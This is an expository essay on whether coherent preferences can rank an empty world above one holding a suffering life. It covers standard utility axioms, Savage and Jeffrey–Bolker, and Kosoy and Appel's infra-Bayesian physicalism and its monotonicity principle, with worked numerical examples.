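# Comparing worlds with and without computation in utility theory

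## The question, and the four worlds used to test it

Utility theory is the part of decision theory that uses numbers to represent how good outcomes are to the agent choosing between them. Economists and philosophers mostly apply it to outcomes that involve people, such as holidays, investments or medical treatments. It seems to apply just as well to whole worlds, including possible worlds that contain nobody. Can an agent with coherent preferences rank a world where nothing happens above one where something does?

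Suppose an engineer can choose which of two universes will exist. The first has no minds or machines, and no computation ever takes place in it. The second contains a single computer, whose only program is a complete simulation of a person in severe pain that lasts for a hundred years. Nobody else lives there to learn or benefit from the simulation. Most people would probably choose the first universe without much thought. Whether they would be right is a moral question, and it is hard to argue about with someone who disagrees. A narrower question is whether a consistent set of preferences can include preferring the first universe, and what a person would have to believe about value, minds or physics to rule that out.

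The question is recent in this form. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, set out a decision theory for what they call physicalist agents, which treat themselves as part of the physical universe and have preferences about which computations the universe runs. ("Infra-Bayesian" refers to how the agent handles uncertainty: it holds a set of probability distributions and prepares for the worst of them.) The mathematics imposes the constraint that running more computations can never make things worse. Kosoy and Appel themselves found this odd, since people can easily imagine worlds they would describe as worse than nothing. A critical essay, *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, objects that the constraint contradicts the intuition that creating suffering people is bad in itself. This objection connects the technical puzzle to a much older debate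 in moral philosophy about whether a miserable life is worse than no life, and whether a happy one is better.

### What it takes for a world to run a computation

The product of 7 and 9 is 63 whether or not anyone ever calculates it. A physical world *runs* the computation when the world's history depends on the result. Suppose someone types 7 × 9 into a pocket calculator and the display shows 63. Had the product been 64, the display would have shown 64, so this world runs the multiplication. Now suppose there is no calculator, nobody works out the product in their head, and nobody ever lays out seven rows of nine stones and counts them. That world's history would be the same whatever the product was, so it does not run the multiplication.

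It sounds odd to ask what would have happened "had the product been 64", because it could not have been. The supposition makes sense only for an agent that has not yet worked out the answer. In the discussion under Kosoy and Appel's post, Kosoy accepts this, saying that for an agent with no uncertainty about 2 + 2, the answer to whether the universe runs 2 + 2 is always yes, so the agent learns nothing from it.

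The test also allows for degrees. In *14*, an episode of Filan's interview podcast AXRP, Kosoy told Filan (2022) that it compares two imagined universes, one in which a program outputs 0 and one in which it outputs 1. If the two look completely different, the universe runs the program. If they look the same, nobody can be sure that it does. If they differ only partly, the universe runs the program with some probability. For a program with two possible outputs, Kosoy and Appel give the probability that the program is not running as at most 1 − *d*, where *d* is the total variation distance between the two distributions over physical outcomes. This distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. For example, a lamp is meant to glow green for 0 and red for 1, but it stays dark one time in five whatever the output. The two distributions overlap only in the dark cases,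 so *d* is 0.8, and the probability that this world does not run the program is at most 0.2.

The exact definition uses tables, each of which lists a result for every program under consideration. Many such tables are conceivable, but only one is correct. Γ is the set of all conceivable tables, and α is the subset compatible with a given complete physical history. A world runs a program when every table in α gives that program the same result, so the more a world computes, the smaller its α. With the calculator in the world, every table in α has 63 in the row for 7 × 9. Without it, α also includes tables with 62 or 64 in that row, because nothing in the history rules them out.

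A physicalist agent's preferences depend only on the correct table and the set α. Whether atoms exist, and where they are, matters only if it affects α. Kosoy and Appel leave out everything else on purpose, because they take what they call a "computationalist stance", on which value belongs to the computations that physical processes carry out and never to the processes themselves.

Their reason is that physical theories change. An agent that wants paperclips, and then learns that the world consists of quantum fields, needs a translation from fields into paperclips before it can want anything in particular. The translation is long and complicated, and each new physical theory needs another one. Worse, it brings back difficulties that Kosoy and Appel built their theory to escape, since a contrived hypothesis about the world can tie strange physical events to whatever the agent values. Computations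 do not need translating, because universes with different physics can run the same one. A selfish agent can value the running of its own program on pleasant inputs (Kosoy's example to Filan is a nice bath and some tasty food). An agent that wants diamonds can value simulations of the physics that defines a diamond. Kosoy and Appel also construct preferences over patterns in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Under the computationalist view of value, an agent can therefore value things that have no minds, such as diamonds or cells on a grid.

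A drawback of the view is that it does not distinguish between a thing and a simulation of it. Filan pressed Kosoy on this by describing two worlds, a quantum one that contains a simulation of a classical universe and a classical one that contains a simulation of a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that, roughly speaking, a physicalist agent cannot prefer either world to the other. Such an agent also cannot want chairs if physics turns out to be classical and sofas if it turns out to be quantum. She acknowledged that a person might find this objectionable, or liberating because it removes the worry that we live in a simulation and therefore do not count.

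Some readers will think that pain needs living tissue. To them, the engineer's second universe contains no pain, only a computer working through a large sum, and they may not care which universe comes about. This disagreement matters a good deal for what counts as a mind, but it doesn't settle the original question, because the engineer would face the same choice if the second universe contained a living person instead of the computer.

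"A world with nothing in it" is also ambiguous. It could mean a world that runs no computation, which would be extremely bare, because on the definition above even simple matter computes a good deal. A planet's path, for example, depends on the solution to an equation. It could also mean a world that runs no *sentient* computation, which might be full of planets, rivers and running calculators, as long as nothing in it feels anything. An agent that cares only about minds will be indifferent between these two worlds, but an agent that wants diamonds may strongly prefer one of them. "Empty world" therefore has to be defined relative to a list of the computations under consideration. An empty world runs none of them, though it may still contain matter. If the list contains only minds, a galaxy of dead rock is an empty world. A world is net-negative for an agent when the agent ranks it below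 the empty world.

### Two lives and four worlds

In the comments under the 2021 post, while correcting a reader's interpretation of the constraint on physicalist agents, Kosoy described an agent that can have only two experiences, seeing a red room or a green room. Each experience corresponds to a program, R for red and G for green, and the universe may run neither program, only one, or both. Her example fits the engineer's choice if R is instead a whole life that goes badly, like the century of pain, and G is a whole life that goes well. Filan used nearly the same pair in the interview, a happy man with a fun life and an unfortunate one who wishes he did not exist.

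| World | What it runs | Utility | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | neither life | 0 | 0 |
| R | the bad life | −5 | 5 |
| G | the good life | +3 | −3 |
| R and G | both lives | −2 | 2 |

The numbers are illustrative, and their exact size doesn't matter. An agent with these utilities likes the G world best, followed by the empty world, the world with both lives, and the R world. The last two are net-negative for this agent. The engineer chooses between the worlds in the first two rows of the table.

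The figure for both lives is the sum of the figures for each. Adding is the simplest rule, but a utility function can assign any number to the combination, and Kosoy and Appel's constructions use the best-off life instead of a total. The table also records only which lives a world runs, not how many times it runs them.

To describe the four worlds in terms of the set α, suppose each program can end in one of two ways, which gives four possible tables of results. The empty world is compatible with all four tables, the R world and the G world are compatible with two each, and the world containing both lives is compatible with only one. The four worlds leave out stranger cases, which Kosoy and Appel describe as entanglement. For example, a world's history might depend on whether the two programs end in the same way without depending on how either one ends.

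### What the numbers mean

A utility function represents an agent's preferences if it gives one option at least as high a number as another exactly when the agent finds the first at least as good. A loss function is a utility function with the sign reversed, so the agent tries to minimize it. Kosoy and Appel use losses, but Kosoy told Filan that this is only a choice of notation. A principle about loss "never increasing" is therefore a principle about utility never falling.

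The empty world is set at 0 for convenience, so that only the net-negative worlds get minus signs. The 0 does not mean that emptiness is neutral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that utilities only place options relative to one another, and that without further assumptions no option has an absolute utility. Adding ten to every figure in the table gives the four worlds 10, 5, 13 and 8. These numbers describe the same preferences, and none of them is negative. Anyone who objects to the agent's preferences has to object to the order in which it ranks the worlds.

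The −5 is the utility that the choosing agent assigns to the R world, not an amount of pain. A callous agent might assign −0.1 to the same world, with the same pain in it.

The distances between the numbers do carry information, and gambles bring it out. Suppose the engineer can start a machine that will run one of the two lives, G with probability *p* and R otherwise. The *expected utility* of starting it is the utility of each result weighted by its probability:

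3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 8*p* − 5

Leaving the machine off gives the empty world, which has a utility of 0. The two options have equal expected utility when *p*, the chance of the good life, is 5/8, so an agent with these utilities starts the machine only if *p* is above 62.5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* sums up the rule in the slogan of choosing the act with the highest expected utility, and treats it as a theory of how people should decide rather than how they do.

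The same calculation, done in reverse, gives utilities their sizes. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to measure how much an agent likes a middling option by finding the gamble between a better and a worse option that the agent considers equally good. Here the empty world lies five eighths of the way up from R to G. The order of the worlds alone doesn't determine that distance. If the utility of the G world were 50 and the other three utilities were unchanged, the order would be the same, but the agent would now accept a fifty-fifty gamble between R and G that it used to refuse, because the expected utility would rise from −1 to 22.5.

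### Coherent preferences and good ones

Here, an agent is *coherent* when its preferences satisfy certain axioms. One, completeness, requires that, of any two options, the agent finds at least one as good as the other. Another, transitivity, requires that if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then it finds C at least as good as A. For a finite set of options, a utility function can represent the preferences exactly when both conditions hold. Von Neumann and Morgenstern added further axioms for gambles, and an agent that satisfies the full set behaves as if it were maximising expected utility.

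The usual argument for transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. Suppose someone prefers the world with both lives to the R world, the empty world to the world with both lives, and the R world to the empty world. Starting from the R world, they swap it for the world with both lives, swap that for the empty world, and then pay a small fee to return to the R world. Each step is an improvement by their own standards, but they end up where they started with less money.

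Completeness has weaker support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether a rational agent must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Comparing a world with somebody in it to a world with nobody seems, if anything, harder. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey and require only that an agent could fill any gaps in its preferences without violating the other axioms.

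The encyclopedia describes decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate. A sadist who ranks the R world first, the world with both lives second, the empty world third and the G world last has complete and transitive preferences, and nobody can pump money out of him by the route above. Showing that a ranking of the empty world is coherent would therefore not show that it is right, though incoherence would be a serious objection to any ranking, however humane it looked.

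## The view that an empty world can be ranked anywhere

Standard decision theory allows an agent to rank the empty world at the top, at the bottom or anywhere in between. The case for this rests on the axioms that von Neumann and Morgenstern introduced in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four axioms in their modern form. Completeness requires the agent to compare every pair of worlds, and transitivity rules out circular preferences. Continuity and independence concern gambles.

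Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B. Continuity requires that the agent find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as getting B for certain.

For independence, suppose again that the agent finds B at least as good as A. One gamble yields either A or a third option, C, and another yields either B or C, with C equally likely in both. Independence requires the agent to find the gamble containing B at least as good as the one containing A.

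The letters can stand for any options, and the axioms don't refer to what a world contains. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, swapping the empty world and the G world throughout those preferences gives new preferences that also satisfy all four.

The point follows more generally from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. For a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy the axioms if and only if the agent maximises the expected value of some utility function. Any four numbers can serve as the utilities of the four worlds, so an agent can rank the empty world anywhere and still satisfy every axiom.

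The engineer's machine runs G with probability *p* and R otherwise. The value of *p* at which the agent is indifferent about starting it depends on *x*, the utility of the empty world. If the other three utilities stay as they were (−5 for R, 3 for G, −2 for both lives), the agent is indifferent when 3*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = *x*, which gives *p* = (*x* + 5)/8.

| Utility of the empty world | Its place among the four | When the agent starts the machine |
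|---|---|---|
| 10 | first | never |
| 0 | second | when *p* is above 0.625 |
| −3 | third | when *p* is above 0.25 |
| −10 | last | always |

All four agents are coherent, including the last one, which would rather have a century of agony than nothing at all.

Independence lets an agent ignore G when G is an equally likely alternative in two gambles, but not when two worlds both contain G. A gamble between R and G produces only one of the two lives, while the fourth world runs both. An agent that ranks the empty world above R may still rank the world with both lives above the world with only G, perhaps because it values variety.

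Continuity does rule out one position that some people will find attractive, in which an agent prefers G to the empty world and the empty world to R, but refuses every gamble that carries a chance of R, however small. For this agent, no gamble between R and G is exactly as good as the empty world, which violates the axiom. The encyclopedia's defence of continuity is that people who say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars will still cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. That is less persuasive here, because the pedestrian takes the risk for himself and the engineer takes it for somebody else. In any case, the agent can coherently refuse these gambles if it decides that the good life is no better than the empty world, because it then has nothing to gain from the machine.

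Independence has critics too, and their best-known example comes from the economist Maurice Allais. One of a hundred numbered tickets is drawn at random. The first choice is between $2,400 whichever ticket is drawn and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the certain $2,400. In the second choice, the 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves $2,400 on 34 tickets or $2,500 on 33. Many of the same people now choose the $2,500. Independence forbids this pair of choices, because within each choice the 66 tickets pay the same under both options. Perhaps the people are right and the axiom is wrong. But dropping an axiom allows more patterns of preference, so an agent is still free to rank the empty world anywhere. At most, an agent that rejects completeness may leave it unranked.

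### Why the sign means nothing by itself

With the original utilities, the agent is indifferent at *p* = 0.625. Now add 5 to every figure. The empty world gets 5, R gets 0, G gets 8 and the world with both lives gets 3. The condition for indifference becomes

8*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 5

and *p* is still 0.625. The constant always drops out, because the probabilities in a gamble add up to 1 and so the gamble gains or loses exactly as much as the empty world does.

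A minus sign therefore means nothing by itself, which is why "net-negative" can only describe a world's place below the empty world.

Some people will want the phrase to mean more than that, for instance that the world is bad in itself and not merely worse than an alternative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, this would take a further argument that a rational agent's preferences should include a privileged option with zero utility. Ratios of distances from that option would then be meaningful. The empty world is an obvious candidate, but the axioms do not require its utility to be zero. They do fix the ratio between two gaps. R lies 5 units below the empty world and G lies 3 above it, and that ratio of 5 to 3 stays the same under any change of zero or unit.

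The numbers also don't measure how strongly anyone feels. The encyclopedia describes two people with identical preferences. One sees the options as ranging from living hell to a dream come true, while the other sees them as ranging from quite bad to bad. Two engineers could differ in the same way about the four worlds and still make the same choice every time.

### Preferring a world without oneself

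Nobody can enjoy the empty world, or feel relieved to be in it. It might seem to follow that nobody can prefer it.

Most philosophers and decision theorists, though, understand a preference as a judgment that one option is better or more desirable than another. The engineer exists when making that judgment but doesn't need to exist in the universe being judged. People often make such judgments, as when a woman buys life insurance because she prefers one future she won't live to see over another. A utility function records how desirable an agent finds a world, which may differ from how well the agent would fare there.

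The objection has more force against an agent that values only its own experiences. Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, points out that a utility function over worlds can depend on things the agent never observes, and that this makes it incompatible with standard reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards it receives. If an agent ranks worlds by the rewards it receives in them, a world without the agent has no rewards to rank it by. The agent's designer could assign that world a value, but the agent's concern for its rewards gives no basis for choosing one.

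### Savage's constant acts

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's gambles have known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Leonard Savage instead showed how to derive an agent's probabilities from its preferences. The empty world is harder to fit into his theory than into theirs.

Savage distinguishes *states*, which are features of the world that the agent is unsure about and cannot control, from *outcomes*, which are what the agent cares about. An *act* assigns an outcome to every state. His theorem requires the agent to have preferences over every such assignment, including *constant acts*, which give the same outcome in every state. The encyclopedia's example is an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains, which Savage's agent must rank even though no one could perform it.

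Suppose one of the states is a universe with nobody in it, and one of the outcomes is that somebody in that universe lives happily. The constant act for this outcome has to produce it in every state, including the one with nobody in it. *A Note on States and Acts in Theories of Decision under Uncertainty* calls such acts incoherent because the consequence contradicts the structure of the state. It considers three ways of dealing with them and finds each unsatisfactory because each limits what choice experiments can reveal about beliefs.

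This view causes a problem for measuring beliefs. Savage infers an agent's beliefs from its bets. If an agent would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, it thinks heads is more likely. Measuring how probable an agent thinks it is that nobody exists would require offering it a prize if nobody exists, but then nobody could collect the prize. No agent needs that bet, though, because any agent considering it already knows that somebody exists.

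The engineer is uncertain about a separate universe, so the engineer can bet ten dollars that it is empty and can collect any winnings whatever it contains. Savage's theorem also needs fewer constant acts than he assumed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, with showing that two distinct constant acts are enough to get essentially his result. Their outcomes could be "the engineer has ten dollars" and "the engineer has nothing", since both are possible whether or not the other universe is empty.

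The engineer can also avoid the difficulty by treating the empty world as an outcome. If the only uncertainty is how a coin lands, heads and tails can each lead to any of the four worlds without contradiction. Savage's constant acts make it hard to measure some beliefs about empty worlds, but they are no reason to think an agent cannot rank one.

### When the description of the world changes

A utility function over worlds needs a list of worlds, and an agent may come to think that its list was wrong. Demski argues against a view he calls "reductive utility", on which a world is a complete configuration of quarks, vibrating strings or whatever is physically fundamental, and the utility function assigns a number to each configuration. An agent with such a function has the same problem as the agent that wanted paperclips and then learned about quantum fields. To rank the R world below the empty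 one, it must first identify the suffering life among the particles, and it must do so again whenever its theory of physics changes.

Demski prefers a framework due to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which utility, or *desirability*, attaches to propositions. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true:

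Des(*q*) = Σ Des(*qᵢ*) · P(*qᵢ* | *q*)

The proposition that somebody lives can be true in three ways: only the bad life is lived, only the good life is, or both are. If the agent gives these probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the desirability of somebody living is −1.25 + 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.25, slightly below the 0 for nobody living. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, it is 0.4, which is above 0. So the same agent, with the same attitude to each life, can rank "nobody lives" above or below "somebody lives" depending on the probabilities it gives the three cases.

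In Jeffrey and Bolker's framework, an agent can always divide a proposition further, so "nobody lives" might split into cases with and without planets, and each of those might split again. The framework does not assume that there are any fully specified worlds, although the formula seems to start from them. The agent needs only to value propositions it can think about and keep those values consistent with one another. Propositions about quarks and propositions about chairs have equal standing. "This person suffers" and "nobody suffers" also have equal standing, and an agent can compare them without a complete theory of physics.

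The framework's main axiom, averaging, requires the desirability of "either *q* or *r*" to lie between those of *q* and *r* when the two exclude each other. It doesn't restrict which of the two is higher, so the empty world can be ranked anywhere here as well. The framework has two small limitations. Bolker's theorem fixes the order of desirabilities, but it does not always determine the distances between them as tightly as von Neumann and Morgenstern's does. Jeffrey's agent also ranks only propositions that it thinks have some chance of being true, so an agent sure of its own existence cannot rank the proposition that nothing has ever existed, though it can rank the proposition that the engineer's new universe will be empty.

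Demski also objects that reductive utility typically requires a computable utility function, meaning one that a program can calculate to any desired precision. In his example, utility is 10 if the agent ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that reads the world's history day by day can stop when it finds a press, but if there is no press, it must read forever.

The empty world raises the same difficulty. A universe's history can be written as an endless row of digits, one per century, with a 1 for a century in which the painful life takes place and a 0 for any other. An agent might want to assign 0 to a row containing only zeros and −5 to a row with a 1 anywhere in it. But a program that answers "about 0" after reading some number of zeros will give the same answer for a universe whose century of pain comes later. The engineer's preference for the empty universe is therefore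 not computable if it is equally strong whenever the pain occurs. It becomes computable if the agent cares less and less about later centuries. Demski takes cases like the button as a reason to give up reductive utility, since an agent can have sensible expectations about whether it will ever press the button without computing the value of a whole history.

Kosoy disagreed in a review posted under *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. She accepted that changing descriptions of the world are a real problem, but thought that Jeffrey and Bolker offer at best a hint of a solution. A full solution would need to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how observations change their desirability, and then prove that the resulting theory gives useful guidance. Demski hopes to get this from logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims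 before proving or refuting them, but Kosoy thought he had not yet shown that it would work. She also saw no need to change frameworks, because infra-Bayesian physicalism keeps the utility function and solves the problem by attaching value to computations.

She asked whether anyone needs utility functions that no program can compute, and she gave a case where Demski's alternative fails too. A program is chosen at random at the start of time, and the agent presses the button on the day the program halts, if it ever does. A computer can easily simulate this process day by day, but the probability that the agent ever presses the button is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The agent therefore cannot compute its expected utility either.

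Demski later conceded that he had included computability in the reductive view to make several points at once, and had set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". He also credited most of the ideas to Jeffrey.

Kosoy's demand for a worked-out theory seems fair, because a list of consistency conditions doesn't specify what an agent should do when its physics changes. But her solution restricts how the agent can rank the empty world, whereas Jeffrey and Bolker's axioms let it rank "nobody lives" anywhere. The restriction comes from the monotonicity principle, which requires that running more computations never increases the loss. Kosoy names this principle as the main caveat to her solution.

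### What the axioms leave undecided

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms permit choosing the universe without the century of pain, but they give no reason for that choice. Any reason has to come from a premise about pain or about the value of a life.

Their theorem also assumes a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A physicalist agent has to work out which computations its universe runs, and it may have no single probability for the answer. Whether it can still rank the empty world anywhere depends on how it forms those beliefs and what it does when it cannot settle them.

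## The view that running more computations is never worse

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* restricts where a physicalist agent can rank the empty world. Kosoy and Appel were trying to describe an agent that treats itself as one part of the physical world, and the mathematics they needed for that also limited what such an agent can want.

### An agent with no special place in the universe

Standard models of an ideal agent sharply separate the agent from everything else, with observations coming in and actions going out. Kosoy and Appel call such agents Cartesian. Their main example is AIXI, an idealised learner that favours the simplest hypotheses that fit its observations. The problem of modelling an agent without this separation is called *naturalized induction*.

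Physical theories don't describe what any particular agent sees. A theory of quantum fields implies nothing about the pixels of a robot's camera until someone adds rules for finding the camera among the fields and translating their values into pixels. These *bridge rules* are long and look arbitrary, and they undermine the agent's preference for simple hypotheses. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy imagined someone throwing a towel over the camera. The agent can describe this very briefly as "all the pixels are black", so a hypothesis in which the laws of physics change whenever it happens is barely more complex than one in which they stay the same. A physicist would dismiss the idea, since nothing in physics singles out that camera. A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't credit the theory of evolution with explaining how it came to exist.

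Kosoy and Appel's agent describes the universe impartially and then looks for itself in the description. It knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent first supposes that its program would respond to a red room by raising its left hand, and then supposes that the program would raise its right hand instead. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, and the hypothesis predicts a red room.

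This removes the need for bridge rules, but the agent now needs a general way to work out which computations a physical universe runs. It also needs this to have preferences, because its loss depends on which computations run. Any limit on what it can establish about running programs therefore limits what it can effectively want.

### What the agent has beliefs about

Some of the notation appeared with the definition of running a computation. The full list is short.

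| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Γ | all conceivable tables of results, each listing one result for every program |
| *y* | the correct table |
| α | the subset of Γ that physics leaves open |
| Φ | all the complete physical histories that a hypothesis considers |
| *x* | one history from Φ |
| Θ | a hypothesis about tables and physical histories together |
| *L*(*y*, α) | the loss when *y* is correct and physics leaves α open |

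A larger α means that the universe runs fewer computations. The correct table is always in α, since physics can't rule out the truth.

Γ also assigns a result to programs that in reality run forever. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, because the agent will never get evidence about those results.

Φ can differ between hypotheses. The agent can consider one hypothesis that describes the world in terms of tennis balls and another that describes it in terms of atoms. Φ does not appear in the loss, so the agent's preferences stay the same when the physics changes.

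An infra-Bayesian agent represents Knightian uncertainty with Θ, a set of probability distributions over pairs of a table and a history. The table and the history are usually correlated in these distributions. For example, someone who has typed a long multiplication into a calculator may not know the product or what the screen will show, but they know the two will match.

### How the bridge transform finds a program

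The *bridge transform* turns a hypothesis about tables and histories into one about tables, histories and α. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a 2025 revision of the theory, calls Kosoy and Appel's version the *liberal* bridge transform and adds a conservative one.

The result is a set of distributions over triples (*y*, α, *x*), and a distribution belongs to the set if it passes two tests. First, α must contain *y* in every triple that has any probability. Second, take any rule that replaces tables with other tables, and apply it to *y* in every triple while leaving α and *x* alone. Throw away each triple whose new table lies outside its α. What remains, once α is ignored, must be something that Θ allowed to begin with. (Throwing triples away leaves probabilities that add up to less than 1. The formalism permits such incomplete distributions, and whenever Θ contains one distribution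 it contains every smaller one.)

The second test is based on the idea that if the history of the world doesn't depend on a computation, then changing the computation's result should give another situation that is possible under the hypothesis.

For example, suppose a program returns 0 or 1, and the agent has no idea which. If it returns 0, a faulty lamp glows green with probability 0.9 and red with probability 0.1. If it returns 1, the lamp glows green with probability 0.3 and red with probability 0.7. How likely is it that this world doesn't run the program?

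If the correct result is 0, the rule "replace 0 with 1" removes the triples in which the world runs the program, because α contains only 0 there and the new table falls outside it. The triples in which the world doesn't run the program survive, because α contains both results. But they now describe a world in which the program returns 1, where the hypothesis gives green a probability of at most 0.3. Red could have a probability of at most 0.1 before the replacement. The cases in which the world doesn't run the program can therefore account for at most 0.3 of green and 0.1 of red, or 0.4 altogether.

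This agrees with the earlier bound of 1 − *d*, which is Kosoy and Appel's Proposition 2.6. The total variation distance *d* is half the sum of the differences between the two distributions:

½(|0.9 − 0.3| + |0.1 − 0.7|) = 0.6

This again gives 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. A lamp with a loose wire could behave this way. With probability 0.6, it shows the program's result correctly. Otherwise, it ignores the program and glows green with probability 0.75. This reproduces both original distributions exactly.

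The agent's ignorance about the result matters here. If it gave each result a single probability of one half, the rule "replace 0 with 1" would move all the cases without a running program onto the result 1. Together with the cases already there, their probability would exceed the one half that the hypothesis allows. So no complete distribution could include cases without a running program, even if the lamp were unplugged. In the discussion under the post, Kosoy says that with ordinary probabilities the transform fails in this way and implies, more or less, that every program is always running.

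### Why the agent can never rule a program out

The 0.4 is an upper limit, because the transform also contains a distribution in which the world certainly runs the program. When α contains only 0 in every triple, replacing 0 with 1 removes everything, and an empty remainder passes the test. So the probability that this world runs the program can be anything from 0.6 to 1, or anything from 0 to 1 with the lamp in the drawer.

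Kosoy and Appel prove that this holds in general (Proposition 2.4). If a distribution belongs to the transform, so does any distribution that shifts probability from a larger α to a smaller one while keeping the correct table and the physical history the same. They call this property *downward closure*, where "down" means towards smaller sets and therefore towards more computation. It holds because a smaller α makes more triples disappear, which makes the second test easier to pass. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* points out the extreme case, in which every hypothesis leaves open the possibility that the universe runs every computation.

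Kosoy and Appel intended this, though it may look like a defect, because of *refinement*, which makes a hypothesis more informative. Suppose an agent describes a room as containing a table and a sealed metal box. Nothing in that description depends on the product of 7 and 9. The agent then looks closer and finds that the box contains a circuit multiplying 7 by 9, so the room does run the multiplication. If the first description had implied that the room certainly did not run it, the more detailed description would contradict the first. Under the liberal transform, the first description allows any probability from 0 to 1 that the room runs the multiplication, and the second narrows it to 1.

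They prove that narrowing a hypothesis never widens its bridge transform, and that describing the same world in finer detail never does either. The finer description adds no computations if the agent can fill it in from the coarser one, perhaps by tossing coins, without finding out the result of any further program, but other detail might add a great many. The agent never knows that it has reached the most detailed level, so it can never be sure that a given program isn't running somewhere below the level it has examined. As an example, Kosoy told Filan that something smaller than quantum fields might encode large numbers of suffering humans.

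The drawback is that an agent can become certain that the universe runs a program but never that it doesn't. Kosoy and Appel see a direct conflict between allowing both kinds of certainty and ensuring that closer inspection only ever narrows the agent's uncertainty, and they chose the latter.

### What happens to the four losses

An infra-Bayesian agent prepares for the worst distribution in its set. If the set always includes distributions with more computation, the agent has to prepare for any loss that more computation might bring.

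Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. For any loss function, we can define a new one whose loss at each α is the largest original loss at that α or at any smaller one that still contains the correct table. The new loss never rises as the universe runs more computations. The proposition states that, for a downward-closed set of distributions, both functions have the same worst expected loss. The proof takes the worst distribution for the new function and moves the probability at each α to where the original function attains that largest loss. The resulting distribution is still in the set because the set is downward-closed, so the original function's worst expected loss is just as high.

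For the four worlds, leaving aside entanglement between the programs, the calculation is short.

| World | Loss as written | What might really be running | Loss the agent acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | any of the four | 5 |
| R | 5 | R, or both lives | 5 |
| G | −3 | G, or both lives | 2 |
| R and G | 2 | both lives | 2 |

Under the designer's loss function, the empty world is five units better than the century of pain. The agent treats the two as equally bad. It doesn't prefer the R world, but it will create it for any small reason, such as a dollar for a charity it cares about.

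The engineer's machine, which runs G with probability *p* and R otherwise, brings out how much has changed. Under the original figures the agent started the machine only if *p* was above 62.5%. Now the expected loss of starting it is

2*p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 3*p*

and the loss of leaving it off is 5. The agent starts the machine whenever *p* is above zero. A one-in-a-million chance of the good life is enough, although the alternative is a hundred years of agony for somebody.

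Kosoy and Appel's definitions allow a loss function that favours the empty world, and nobody has shown that such a function is contradictory. But an agent that uses their theory will behave exactly as if it had a different loss function, under which running more computations is never worse, as the monotonicity principle requires. Since both loss functions lead to the same choices, Kosoy and Appel conclude that one might as well require the loss to be monotone from the start.

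### Where the result comes from

Kosoy explained the reasoning informally to Filan. It is always possible that a program is running, and the agent resolves this uncertainty by considering the worst case. In the worst case, a bad program runs whatever the agent does, so there is no point in preferring that it not run.

That argument needs both of its premises. If an agent could not rule out a hidden century of pain but gave it a probability of 1%, it would expect a loss of 0.05 from the empty world and 5 from the R world, so it would choose the empty one. Being unable to exclude a possibility is common, and it affects the ranking only because the agent doesn't assign the possibility a probability and plans for the worst. But Kosoy and Appel can't give the agent such a probability, because with ordinary probabilities their transform can no longer distinguish running programs from idle ones.

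An infra-Bayesian agent's pessimism is limited by what it observes. A commenter on *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* points out that the agent can see that the chair in its room isn't broken and infer that something keeps chairs intact. It therefore has no reason to break the chair on the theory that everything is already as bad as possible. But the agent couldn't rule out suffering at a scale it hasn't examined by looking around in the same way.

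Kosoy, who evidently wrote the first reply under that essay, agrees that the principle depends on a particular kind of uncertainty, in which anything might be simulated somewhere. Kosoy defends this assumption because it gives hypotheses natural mathematical properties under refinement, and conjectures that these properties matter for learning, but adds that nobody yet knows whether they are necessary. This seems to me the weakest part of the argument, because it ranks a century of agony equal to nothing on the basis of a technical conjecture about learning, without any premise about pain or the value of a life.

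### What the principle leaves open

A commenter on the post read the principle as a baseline to which the agent adds its particular likes and dislikes. Kosoy replied that the principle is only a set of inequalities. Among the four worlds, the empty world must have at least as great a loss as either R or G, and R and G must each have at least as great a loss as the world with both lives. The empty world is therefore worst or tied for worst, and the world with both lives is best or tied for best.

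The inequalities don't compare R with G, so a monotone agent can think the good life is far better than the bad one, and will then choose it whenever it has to choose between them. The agent may also care about the results of computations, and not only about which ones run, because the principle compares only situations with the same correct table.

An agent that accepts this principle can still prefer some societies without suffering to others with it. Kosoy told Filan that an agent can treat a whole society, including its people and their interactions, as a single computation. Suppose everybody in one society is content, while one member of another is in constant pain. The pain affects how the neighbours behave, so the two societies are different programs, like G and R, rather than the same program with another added. The agent can therefore prefer the first. The principle applies when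 one universe runs everything that another runs and more. This is the case when the addition is a sufferer sealed off from everyone else, and also in the engineer's second universe.

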